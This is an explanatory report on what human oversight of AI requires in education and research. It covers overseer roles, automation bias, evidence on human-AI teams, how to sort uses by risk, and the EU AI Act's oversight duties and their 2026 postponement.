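# Human oversight of AI in research and education: what it requires in practice

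## What human oversight of AI means in a school, a university or a laboratory

Human oversight of AI means assigning a person to monitor an AI system and giving them the power to change or stop what it does. This person, the overseer, might be a teacher who checks marks suggested by a machine, or a chemist who supervises a robot running experiments overnight. Schools, universities and laboratories that adopt AI usually promise that a person will stay in charge, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for some uses, including grading. How well institutions keep this promise depends on practical details, some as small as a menu setting.

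In Singapore's schools, for example, teachers can attach an AI tool, the Short Answer Feedback Assistant, to a written question on the education ministry's learning platform. The teacher supplies a mark scheme, the pupil submits an essay of up to about 500 words, and the tool suggests a mark and gives some feedback. Whether the teacher can edit the mark before the pupil sees it depends on the type of quiz, according to the ministry's help page for teachers, *(C1,iii) Add Short Answer Feedback Assistant (Enhanced)*. In a "Teacher Marked Quiz", the pupil sees nothing until the teacher releases the result, and until then the teacher can edit both the mark and the feedback. In the other types, the pupil gets the feedback straight after submission, and the teacher can add to it but cannot edit the mark. New quizzes are set to one of these automatic types by default, so a teacher who wants to confirm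 marks first has to change the setting.

The tool uses a language model, a program that has learned patterns from an enormous body of text and writes by producing text that fits them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* how such text can be fluent but false. Models rarely misspell because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern reveals a stranger's birthday, and an invented date looks just like a real one. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong before any further training. Further training does not fix the problem, because most tests of AI reward guessing by giving a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". In May 2025 they asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three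 different wrong dates.

When someone checks a model's marking, a misreading of the pupil's argument can be hard to spot because it is written as clearly as a sound comment. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people judge answers from several models over three rounds. As the tasks grew denser, the judges relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers. The tasks and the scoring forms both changed between rounds, so the study cannot attribute this shift to density alone. Asking the model to justify itself is not a reliable safeguard either. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites experiments in which people found a model's explanation persuasive even though its answer was wrong.

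### In the loop and on the loop

Definitions of oversight differ mainly in how much they require of the person. The starting definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) requires only that at least one person supervises a system, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) adds that the activity must be deliberate and assigned by somebody, which excludes a teacher who just happens to notice an odd mark. It also adds that the purpose must be to reduce risk, so oversight succeeds when harms become rarer and milder.

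*AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes three roles for a person overseeing an AI system. A human in the loop takes an active part in the system's decisions and guides or corrects them as they happen. A human on the loop lets the system run and steps in when something looks wrong, and a human in command keeps ultimate authority over the system. Singapore's Ministry of Education uses the first term in *Guidelines for IHL Educators When Using AI Tools for Grading and Assessment* (2026), a reply to a parliamentary question. It states that university and college staff keep responsibility for final grades by "remaining in-the-loop" and reviewing individual results.

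The phrase is used loosely, though. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) point out that computer scientists apply it both to a worker who provides labels that a learning system needs and to a manager who could, in theory, override a hiring recommendation. They propose a causal test based on whether an output would still take effect without the person. If it would not, the person is in the loop and works like a gate. If it would, but the person could have prevented or altered it, the person is on the loop and works like a switch.

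By this test, the teacher of a Teacher Marked Quiz on the Singapore platform is clearly a gate. If she chooses an automatic quiz type for the same pupils, using the same tool, she is at most a weak switch, because the mark has already gone out and she cannot edit it. Older scales of automation treat that difference as one step among many. On the scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, a computer that acts only if a person approves sits one level below a computer that acts unless a person vetoes it in time. Baum and Laux think this is the most important break in the scale, and that the scale does not mark it.

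They also conclude, contrary to everyday usage, that a compulsory approval step performed as routine provides no oversight. They define an overseer as someone systematically prepared to monitor the process consciously and placed to intervene in it, so as to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. A teacher who releases thirty suggested marks without reading them does not meet that definition. The process requires her approval, but she gives it whether a mark is right or wrong, so it does not protect a pupil whose mark is wrong.

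The distinction between a gate and an overseer may seem to be only a matter of definition, since a teacher who reads each essay before releasing its mark is both. Baum and Laux agree that she holds both roles, but they regard the combination as a hazard because someone whose job is to keep the process moving has less distance from it. Where nobody else can do the checking, they suggest asking a second person to look at patterns across many decisions, or building the system to display disagreements between the front-line judgement and an independent benchmark.

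Laboratories also use human approval as a check on AI, with the same risk that it becomes a formality. *PUDA* (2026), a control system for automated laboratories, lets an AI agent (a language model that uses tools to plan and carry out many steps by itself) draft a protocol, explain what the hardware will do, and wait for a person's approval before it moves instruments or heats a reactor. *Safe-SDL* (2026) warns that as such laboratories get faster, operators will know less and less, relative to the system, about what it is doing, and may approve its actions without properly checking them.

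### Before, during and after

Correcting a system from outside can happen at three points in time, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory, synchronous and asynchronous.

A teacher sets limits beforehand when she writes the mark scheme or tells the tool to cap the mark of any answer that omits a particular concept. In the laboratory that *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes, researchers approve the limits of a series of experiments, and an AI agent then chooses measurements within them. The agent cannot change the limits or access the instrument directly. A researcher also has to enable the run, and so acts as a gate at the start and sets limits for the rest. In a real screen of oxidants, the agent flagged failed sample transfers and identified the best-performing oxidant, and an independent analysis of the data reproduced the agent's ranking. Baum and Laux count limits as oversight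 only if somebody can look at the results and revise the limits; otherwise, they consider them part of the design.

Live oversight is harder to find in a classroom than it may seem. Baum and Laux count oversight as live if the person can step in before the output takes effect, however much time that allows. A teacher who runs an automatic quiz during a lesson can keep the monitoring page open and add comments while her pupils are still writing, but by then each pupil has read the AI's feedback. If the school held results overnight and released them automatically in the morning, a teacher who looked through them in the evening and could stop a bad one would meet the criterion. Laboratory oversight takes a more familiar form. At Google's automated wet laboratory, where a robot handles real liquids and samples, researchers still vet the sequences, check the protocols and supervise the robot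 as it runs, according to 张 (2026) in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*. Sisson (2026) describes robots that work around the clock, and the article's title, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes the students' role.

Reviewing records afterwards suits larger volumes. University tutors in a study by Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, read anonymised logs of a statistics chatbot's conversations each week. According to *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), the framework behind Google's laboratory records every run, and a reviewer can follow the code line by line alongside video of the robot and each sample well's history. Late review can improve future answers and runs, but it cannot change an answer a student has already read or recover a sample a robot has already used up.

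### What makes an overseer effective

A person can be in a position to oversee an AI system and still be ineffective. Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions, and the Singapore teacher who is shown a suggested mark can fail any of them.

She has to know enough to recognise a wrong mark and to know what to do about it, which they call epistemic access. She needs to have read the essay as well as the AI's account of it, and to know the mark scheme and the tool's weak spots. The ministry itself warns that the tool may be inaccurate and may not suit questions that involve calculation. In a laboratory, even a careful reading may not be enough. 张 reports that in one of Google's screens, the system rated a new molecule as an improvement until a control experiment showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target.

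She must also be able to change the outcome (causal power). The requirements for this vary. For an AI that ranks university applicants, Sterz and colleagues think it might be enough if the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the supplier. A pseudo-option, such as a stop button that does nothing, does not count. The teacher can change the mark only until she releases the result. In the Singapore Ministry of Education's *(B1) Mark Teacher Marked Quizzes*, she enters and saves a mark for each question and then releases the results, after which the platform allows her to add or edit comments but not marks.

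The third condition is self-control, meaning that she can decide on a course of action and follow it through. In practice, this requires keeping her attention on the work. Even conscientious people lose attention when a task is dull or they are exhausted. Using a tool to save time also discourages careful checking. Tushara (2026), in *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays*, quotes Ghazali Abdul Wahab, a lead English teacher who uses another of the ministry's tools, Markly. He said that marking six rounds of drafts by hand would take him practically a whole term, but with the AI's help the class finishes in three weeks. Teachers are supposed to review, edit or reject Markly's suggestions before pupils see them, and every minute they spend doing so reduces the time saved.

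The last requirement is fitting intentions. The teacher must care more about giving the pupil the right mark than about finishing quickly. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist overseer of an admissions system who has all the necessary knowledge, power and self-control, but overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Ordinary rules can also distort motives. If a school requires a written report for every mark a teacher changes and none for those she accepts, she may start accepting marks she doubts.

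On this account, the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for an outcome. A head teacher who blames a teacher for a wrong mark that the teacher could not have noticed or corrected is therefore blaming the wrong person. The conditions are a conceptual proposal, left deliberately vague about how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", and they do not establish how often real people meet them. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge critics, most prominently Ben Green, who doubt that people can supervise AI reliably and think oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. Institutions also often buy an AI system to improve on human judgement and then appoint the same humans to check it.

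### Automation bias and anchoring

Two biases recur in research on checking. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgement or other evidence should lead them to reject it. Anchoring is their tendency to stay close to the first number or draft they see before deciding.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI assistance in pathology, turns both into things one can count. It records automation bias where a person's unaided estimate was right, the AI's was wrong, and the person's estimate with the AI's help was wrong too. For anchoring it measures how far the person moved:

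pull = |aided − unaided| / (|aided − AI| + |aided − unaided|)

Suppose a teacher would have given an essay 12 out of 20, sees the AI suggest 16, and settles on 15. She has moved 3 marks and stopped 1 short of the AI's mark, so the pull is 3 / (1 + 3), or 0.75. A pull of 0 would mean she had kept her own mark, and a pull of 1 would mean she had adopted the AI's. The formula does not include the correct mark, so a high pull does not show that her marking got worse. If the essay deserved 16, anchoring brought her closer to the correct mark.

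### Who can see and change what

No overseer sees the whole system. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of how the AI behaves over many cases, and compliance oversight, which enforces rules and contracts. Their worked examples come mostly from hospitals, but the division applies fairly directly to education and research.

| Who | Can see | Can change |
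|---|---|---|
| Teacher or tutor | The student's work and history, and the AI's response to it | A single mark or comment before release; the mark scheme |
| Researcher | The protocol, the samples, the record of each run | The limits of a series of experiments; whether a run starts; what to try next |
| Developer | Performance over many users, including slow decline | The model, the interface, the code that drives the instruments |
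| Institution | Results of trials before adoption; reports from staff | Which tools staff may use, how much time they get for checking, whether to suspend a tool |

The people in the top row know things that nobody further down can easily find out. One of Ghazali's pupils, Chloe Loh, told Tushara that the AI sometimes uses complicated terms, whereas her teacher "knows what my weak spots are". But a teacher cannot retrain the model, and she cannot tell from one class whether it marks a whole group of pupils too harshly. Developers and institutions have to do those jobs. According to the ministry's parliamentary reply, Singapore's universities and colleges allow only approved platforms, and before using a grading tool they test its reliability and remove personal identifiers from student work.

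Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, report that researchers at a 2025 workshop agreed that no single form of oversight is enough and that oversight requires coordinated teaching, technical and subject expertise. They also noted that monitoring an AI system closely often means collecting a great deal of data about the students who use it, a drawback that the table leaves out.

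People who oversee an AI tool need a way to report its errors to somebody who can change it. A teacher who finds that the tool has made the same marking mistake on ten essays can correct those ten marks, but pupils in other schools will keep getting wrong marks until her report reaches that person. Adding overseers does not guarantee that anyone acts. Gaube and colleagues documented an AI hiring system with two formally designated overseers and found a risk that each would leave the job to the other.

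## Deciding which uses need a human overseer, and why

Checking AI output takes staff time, and a school that tries to check everything will probably check most of it badly. An institution therefore has to choose which uses get an overseer, and the choice depends on what it wants the overseer for.

In *ChatGPT for good?*, Kasneci, Sessler and colleagues (2023) called human oversight "indispensable" for reducing bias when schools use language models. They wanted teachers and subject experts to review the models' output, and someone to keep testing whether the models served some groups of students worse than others. Researchers at a workshop reported by Viberg and colleagues (2026) considered oversight necessary but not sufficient for human agency, meaning people's capacity to make informed choices and act on them. Doucet (2026) makes a broader argument in *Teaching, AI, and the Human Core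 of Education*, a paper for the teachers' union federation Education International, that technology must serve the relationship between student and teacher. These positions rest on different arguments, which do not all support the same kind of oversight.

### What people know that the system does not

One argument is that teachers and researchers know things about a case that the AI does not. Doucet's teacher notices the hesitation behind a correct answer, or the misconception under polished language. Kadir, Liow and colleagues (2026), in *From Misconceptions to Evidence*, studied four designs for AI learning apps from a workshop for science teachers. Each design started from a particular difficulty in learning science, such as explaining invisible particles, or pupils starting mole calculations without the formulas they need. Yet only two gave the teacher explicit control over anything,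 and only two named a safeguard. Kadir and colleagues acknowledge that the teachers may have taken these for granted, but a developer working from the other designs would have to guess who could correct the app.

The argument holds only if the teacher's knowledge improves the final decision, which requires her to recognise when the AI is wrong and accept its output when it is right.

### Does adding a person improve the result?

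Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested this assumption in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They calculated 370 effect sizes as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a correction for small samples. On a test with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of about 5 points.

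People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface and equally accurate AI on different tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 55% of the time and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

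Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how a conscientious checker can do harm. Suppose a tool marks 1,000 scripts and gets 50 wrong. A teacher corrects 60% of the errors (her catch rate), which is 30, but she also changes 2% of the 950 correct marks to wrong ones, which is 19. Wrong marks fall from 50 to 39. If a better tool gets only 20 wrong, the same teacher corrects 12 and spoils about 20, so wrong marks rise from 20 to about 28. Checking reduces the number of errors only if

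error rate × catch rate > (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs spoiled

This counts every error equally. A teacher who corrects a few badly wrong marks may still be well worth having, even if they also shift some accurate marks by a point.

The 2024 result is also partly out of date. Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, and about 85% of the effect sizes came from tasks with a fixed set of options. On tasks that involved creating something, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but not distinguishable from zero. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the overall loss also disappears in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

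However, when Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise with 420 papers on generative AI, people with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53) and again fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes allowed the second comparison. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat the benefit of dividing tasks as a hypothesis to test.

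If it holds, a school would do better to give the teacher a part of the job that the AI does not do than to ask her to check everything the AI does. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, which is what many institutions mean by a human in the loop. As AI overtakes experts at some research choices, that arrangement may improve the average result on fewer tasks. Improving the average result is not the only reason to appoint an overseer, though, and the experiments were not designed to show whether a person would stop a rare disaster or who should be accountable for one.

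### Who answers for a decision

A student who receives a wrong mark needs someone who can explain and correct it. Doucet argues that people remain accountable when AI informs their judgement, but that accountability often disappears when AI replaces it. His example is the 2020 grading of A-levels, the British school-leaving exams. An algorithm from the exams regulator, Ofqual, lowered nearly 40% of teacher-assessed grades. Poorer students were twice as likely to lose out, and responsibility for the harm remained diffuse.

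Making a named person responsible for each decision seems to solve this only if that person has real control. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Elish accepts that their actions made the accident worse, but objects that they were blamed instead of the designers and managers who had created those conditions. A lecturer who has to sign off 300 AI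 marks in an afternoon could likewise be blamed for errors made under conditions that others created.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, thinks the harm goes beyond misplaced blame. He examined 41 policy documents, some of which restricted decisions made solely by machine, while others required human discretion and the strictest required "meaningful" oversight. He concludes from the research that people cannot reliably provide the oversight that any of these policies call for. They follow bad advice from algorithms and override good advice, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify. A promise of human review can therefore make a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. It also gives the institution an excuse. Austria's public employment service, for example, praised the precision of the algorithm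 it used to assess job seekers, then told critics it was only a "second opinion".

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before they use it. He does not want to leave decisions to the machine. If staff would have to override a tool constantly, he thinks the agency should repair or drop it.

Green's evidence is older than today's language models and comes largely from courts, policing and laboratory experiments. It also includes an exception, in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. Green thought explanations could make people trust wrong advice, but in the 2026 update, people gained more from AI that explained itself. His point about power still applies to schools. A teacher can answer for the mark she gives, but whoever bought the tool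 and set her workload has to answer for those choices.

### Relationships, skills and repairs

Doucet's central argument is that teaching is a relationship. Students take risks and accept guidance when they trust somebody who knows them, and a system that does not know them cannot take over that role. This is a good reason to protect the time teachers spend with students, but that does not include time spent reading AI comments. In the workshop Viberg and colleagues describe, participants observed that automating some tasks, even without human oversight, could free teachers to help students use the feedback.

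Diebold made a similar objection in *The Department of Education Shouldn’t Treat Human in the Loop*, written in 2023 for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The US Department of Education had recommended keeping humans in the loop by default for all AI in education. Diebold replied that if a person had to take part in everything an after-school AI tutor did, children with no parent available to help with homework could be left with nothing. This argument is persuasive against constant supervision, but much less so against a weekly review of the tutor's logs.

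Her other example is an algorithm proposed in Boston in 2018 that would have distributed convenient school start times more evenly among racial groups. The district abandoned it after public protest. The dispute was over whether to adopt the system, so it provides little evidence about whether somebody should have checked its output.

People who stop doing a task may also lose the skill they need to check it. The most direct evidence comes from a medical study by Budzyń and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. They looked at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomised, and a change in the mix of patients could explain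 some of the drop.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before the AI was introduced and 27.2% after it was removed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial included too few doctors to rule out a modest decline.

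The evidence on learners is more worrying. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practised mathematics with unrestricted AI. When they later worked without the AI, they did worse than students who had never had it. An AI tutor with built-in scaffolding largely prevented this harm.

Approving AI output may do little to maintain a skill. Doucet cites research by the Alberta Teachers' Association in which teachers reported doing less original design and more fixing of AI output. A school worried about teachers losing skills should have them plan some lessons and mark some scripts from scratch.

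People who use a tool every day also run into faults that its developers never saw in testing. This is a reason to have the reporting routes described earlier, but it does not require anyone to approve each output. Reporting also achieves nothing if managers ignore the reports. Before the Three Mile Island accident, a clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks, but managers chose to keep the reactor running.

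### Sorting uses by risk

The first step in deciding on oversight is to name the exact decision that the AI will influence. "AI for marking" is too broad, because it covers both a comment on a practice paragraph and the mark that decides a degree.

The next step is to estimate how likely the AI is to get that decision wrong and how much harm an error would do. AI4T's *Teacher in the Loop* (2022), training material for teachers, sorts uses this way, following a 2020 report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. If an application marks high-stakes exams or diagnoses learning disabilities, a teacher should review its recommendation before anyone acts on it. If an application suggests the next exercise, the teacher needs only an overview. An app that pupils use outside school, with a low chance of minor harm, needs no oversight from the teacher.

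Kandikatla and Radeljić also consider how much the AI's output influences the decision. They rate this influence, and the consequence of an error, as low, medium or high. In their example, a model predicts which students may drop out. Its influence is high because the institution uses the predictions to allocate tutoring and counselling. The consequence of an error is medium because a false alarm can discourage or stigmatise a student. The overall risk is medium-high, so a counsellor or teacher should review each prediction before acting on it. Their scheme has no category for uses that need no overseer, which seems too strict for something like a vocabulary game.

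The kind of oversight needed also depends on whether anyone can undo the effect, and on who would notice that it needed undoing. If correction is quick and easy, a person on the loop may be enough. If correction is impossible, the check has to come before the effect. Kandikatla and Radeljić similarly ask whether anyone could detect an error before it does harm.

Finally, the institution chooses a form of oversight, or none, and applies Green's test by checking whether there is evidence that a person in that position would catch the error. If there isn't, the institution has to test the tool more thoroughly, narrow its use or do without it.

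### Six uses worked through

The ratings below are judgements about typical cases. An institution that has measured a tool's error rate should use that instead.

| Use | Exact decision | Likelihood of error | Severity | Can anyone undo it? | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson draft | What to teach tomorrow | Medium | Low | Yes, in the next lesson | The teacher's normal preparation |
| Practice feedback | Which comment a pupil reads | Medium | Low | Usually, if somebody notices | On the loop, with regular samples |
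| Final mark | What goes on the student's record | Medium | High | On appeal, perhaps too late | In the loop |
| Admissions ranking | Whose application gets a full reading | Medium, and hard to see | High | Rarely | In the loop, with power to suspend the tool |
| Literature search | Which papers to leave out | Medium | Depends on who relies on the review | Yes, before publication | On the loop, with samples of rejected papers |
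| Laboratory experiment | Whether to start a physical run | Low within tested limits | Depends on the materials | Often not | In the loop at the start, on the loop during the run |

A lesson draft needs no separate overseer because the teacher has to read it to teach it. Doucet warns about drafts that have the headings and timings of a real lesson but take no account of the class, and he expects teachers in underfunded schools to have the least time to fix them. The need for an overseer also depends on the content. If the draft includes a chemistry practical, someone competent has to check the quantities and safety instructions before the lesson.

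Leaving AI feedback on practice work unchecked is riskier than it looks, because the pupils reading it are often the least able to spot a mistake. But if a teacher had to approve every comment, pupils would lose the benefit of an immediate reply. Having teachers check regular samples, and giving pupils a button to query a comment, seems a reasonable compromise.

An appeal is a poor substitute for having a person check a final mark before its release. Green points out that a right to human review afterwards puts the burden of seeking it on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to do so.

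Staff can miss errors in an AI's admissions ranking if they check only the top of the list. If they read the top 200 of 2,000 applications, they can remove a weak candidate but will never find a strong one at number 900. They would also need to read a random sample of the rest, and somebody should compare results across groups of applicants. On Kandikatla and Radeljić's scale, admissions ranking probably has high influence and high consequence. They rate bank loans the same way, and want a person to make the final decision on them and be able to pause the system if bias appears.

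In the automated literature search for the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, AI agents screened 15,495 records and rejected 13,092 of them on title and abstract. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check, not a formal test of reliability. Even if somebody checked 30 randomly chosen rejections and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be almost 10% (at 95% confidence), or more than 1,200 wrongly rejected papers. That hardly matters for a student's background reading, but the sample should be much larger for a review that will guide medical treatment or school policy.

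For laboratories, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists (2026)* advises deciding when to accept an AI's recommendation automatically and when a person must review it, so that nobody is in the loop only as a formality. In the oxidant screen described earlier, researchers approved the limits and left the choices within them to the AI. Whoever watches the run also needs direct readings of anything that could become dangerous, which the operators at Three Mile Island did not have.

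## Finding out what the law and the regulators require

Lawmakers and regulators have already made some of these choices. An EU university cannot decide that ranking applicants is low-risk, and an exam board in England cannot leave marking scripts to an AI. But much of the material schools receive on this subject is advice, is still a draft, or describes a duty that has not started yet. An institution needs to know which it is reading before it spends money on compliance.

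### The education uses on the EU's list

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and places strict duties on a longer list of high-risk ones. Point 3 of the Act's Annex III lists four uses in education and vocational training:

- deciding who gets access or admission to an institution, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or be able to access
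- monitoring students and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests

The list is law, but what each item covers is open to interpretation. The most detailed guide is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it released for consultation in May. The guidelines are advisory, and the Commission can still change them.

The draft treats AI used for summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, as high-risk, but not AI used for formative evaluation, which helps a student improve. An AI that proposes marks for a quiz is therefore high-risk if the marks count towards a final grade, while an AI that comments on a practice essay is not. A learning assistant that coaches students is also high-risk if it writes end-of-unit reports that the teacher uses for final grades. Singapore's feedback tool could be high-risk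 in a European school, depending on what the marks were for.

The Commission's reading may be narrower than the law, and a court could disagree with it. The annex, as Media & Learning (2026) quotes it, covers the evaluation of outcomes even when they are "used to steer the learning process". An adaptive tutor seems to do this when it moves a struggling pupil to easier material, yet the Commission puts adaptive tutors outside the list.

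The examples below come from the European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page on its AI Act website.

| What the AI does | Commission's view | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluates applications and transcripts for admission | High-risk | It affects the applicant's right to study |
| Suggests degree courses to a school pupil | Outside the list | It informs the pupil's own choice |
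| Proposes marks for tests that count | High-risk | It contributes to a final grade |
| Corrects a learner's pronunciation | Outside the list | Nobody uses the result for grading |
| Averages marks already given | Exempt | It performs a narrow procedural task |
| Places new students in beginner or advanced classes | High-risk | It affects the level of education they get |
| Watches for cheating in an exam | High-risk | It monitors behaviour during a test |
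| Checks homework for plagiarism | Outside the list | It does not monitor a test |

The European Commission says explicitly that a provider cannot avoid high-risk status simply by requiring human involvement, so an AI system that marks students' work is still high-risk if a person approves its marks. A provider can claim an exemption if the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already completed, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares material for an assessment. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate them. The Commission expects education systems to do this often.

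One of the Commission's exemptions looks generous. It covers an invigilator who suspects a student of cheating in an online test and uses an AI tool to confirm or reject the suspicion. The tool analyses the student's data, including keystrokes and mouse movements, and reports whether they fit known patterns of cheating. The Commission regards this as improving a completed human activity. But the tool evaluates an individual student based on her behaviour, which looks a lot like profiling, and an invigilator who already suspects her has little reason to question a report that confirms the suspicion.

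Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends for the system. Under Article 25 of the Act, a body that changes this purpose so that the system becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. A university can do this without realising when it uses a general-purpose chatbot to mark exams. Amendments passed in July 2026, in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), require the original provider to help with documentation and technical access, unless that provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

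Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban would probably cover a camera system that claims to detect bored pupils.

### What providers must build and what deployers must do

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, while the deployer uses it. For an AI marker, the provider is usually a software company and the deployer is the school or university.

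Article 14 covers the provider. In the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk system must have a design that lets people oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it is going wrong
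- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely

An AI marker might meet these requirements with a screen that shows the essay beside the suggested mark, a plain account of the answers it marks badly, an edit button, and a way to halt a batch. The Act does not prescribe any of these features. Its two-person rule applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, so it does not require two people to check a mark.

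According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a university that deploys a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and make sure any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If the university has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or rights at risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the national regulator.

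The university must also tell students when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them. Before using such a system in the workplace, the university, as an employer, must inform the affected staff and their representatives. It must keep the system's automatic logs, if it controls them, for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months. If a student can appeal against a mark nine months later, six months is probably too short, although data-protection law may limit how long the university can keep the logs.

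These duties match much of what Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer. Article 14 covers knowledge of the system and power over its output, and Article 26 adds competence and authority. Neither article sets a maximum caseload or a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. A university could train its lecturers, give them full authority to change marks, and still allow them less than a minute per script. It would then have to argue that this was enough time to meet Article 26's requirement of "necessary support".

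The clause on automation bias may also change little, because Green found that training does not eliminate the bias. An institution that wants to know whether its overseers catch errors will have to measure that itself.

### What changed in 2026

These duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for all the uses in Annex III, including the four in education. In the amending regulation, the EU attributed the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. It did not change the wording of either article. A supplier who claims today that its marking tool "complies with Article 14" is describing preparation for a future duty, and a school can reasonably ask for evidence.

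The postponement also enlarges a gap in the Act. Under Article 111, the high-risk duties apply to a system marketed before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to a recital (an explanatory passage before the articles), this exemption covers a whole type and model. A provider that has lawfully sold one copy before the date can therefore keep selling others of the same design without meeting those duties.

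Critics raised this while the amendments were still being negotiated. Soares (2026), in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, quotes the Green MEP Sergey Lagodinsky, who called the provision "a loophole" and warned that it gave companies an incentive to market risky systems early. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, gave the example of a hiring system that might stay outside the law indefinitely if nobody altered it substantially.

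The final text closes part of the gap by requiring providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030, whatever the age of the system. If a company first sells an AI marker in November 2027 and never changes its design significantly, a private college that buys it in 2029 may never have any duties under Article 26, but a public authority that buys it will have them from August 2030.

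How long the exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change. Companies that build on language models often replace the underlying model, and a new model can mark quite differently from the old one. Neither the article nor the recital makes clear whether such a replacement counts as a significant change. A college that does not want to wait for an answer can write the requirements of Articles 14 and 26 into its contract.

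The amendments also weakened the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which applies to every provider and deployer, including a school that only uses an AI lesson planner. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* compares the two versions. Institutions previously had to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff who use AI. They now have to take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

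This duty is still binding and is in force now. A school that gives its teachers no help in understanding the AI they use would struggle to show that it had complied. Despite the change, Article 26 will still require overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence and training.

### The exemption for scientific research

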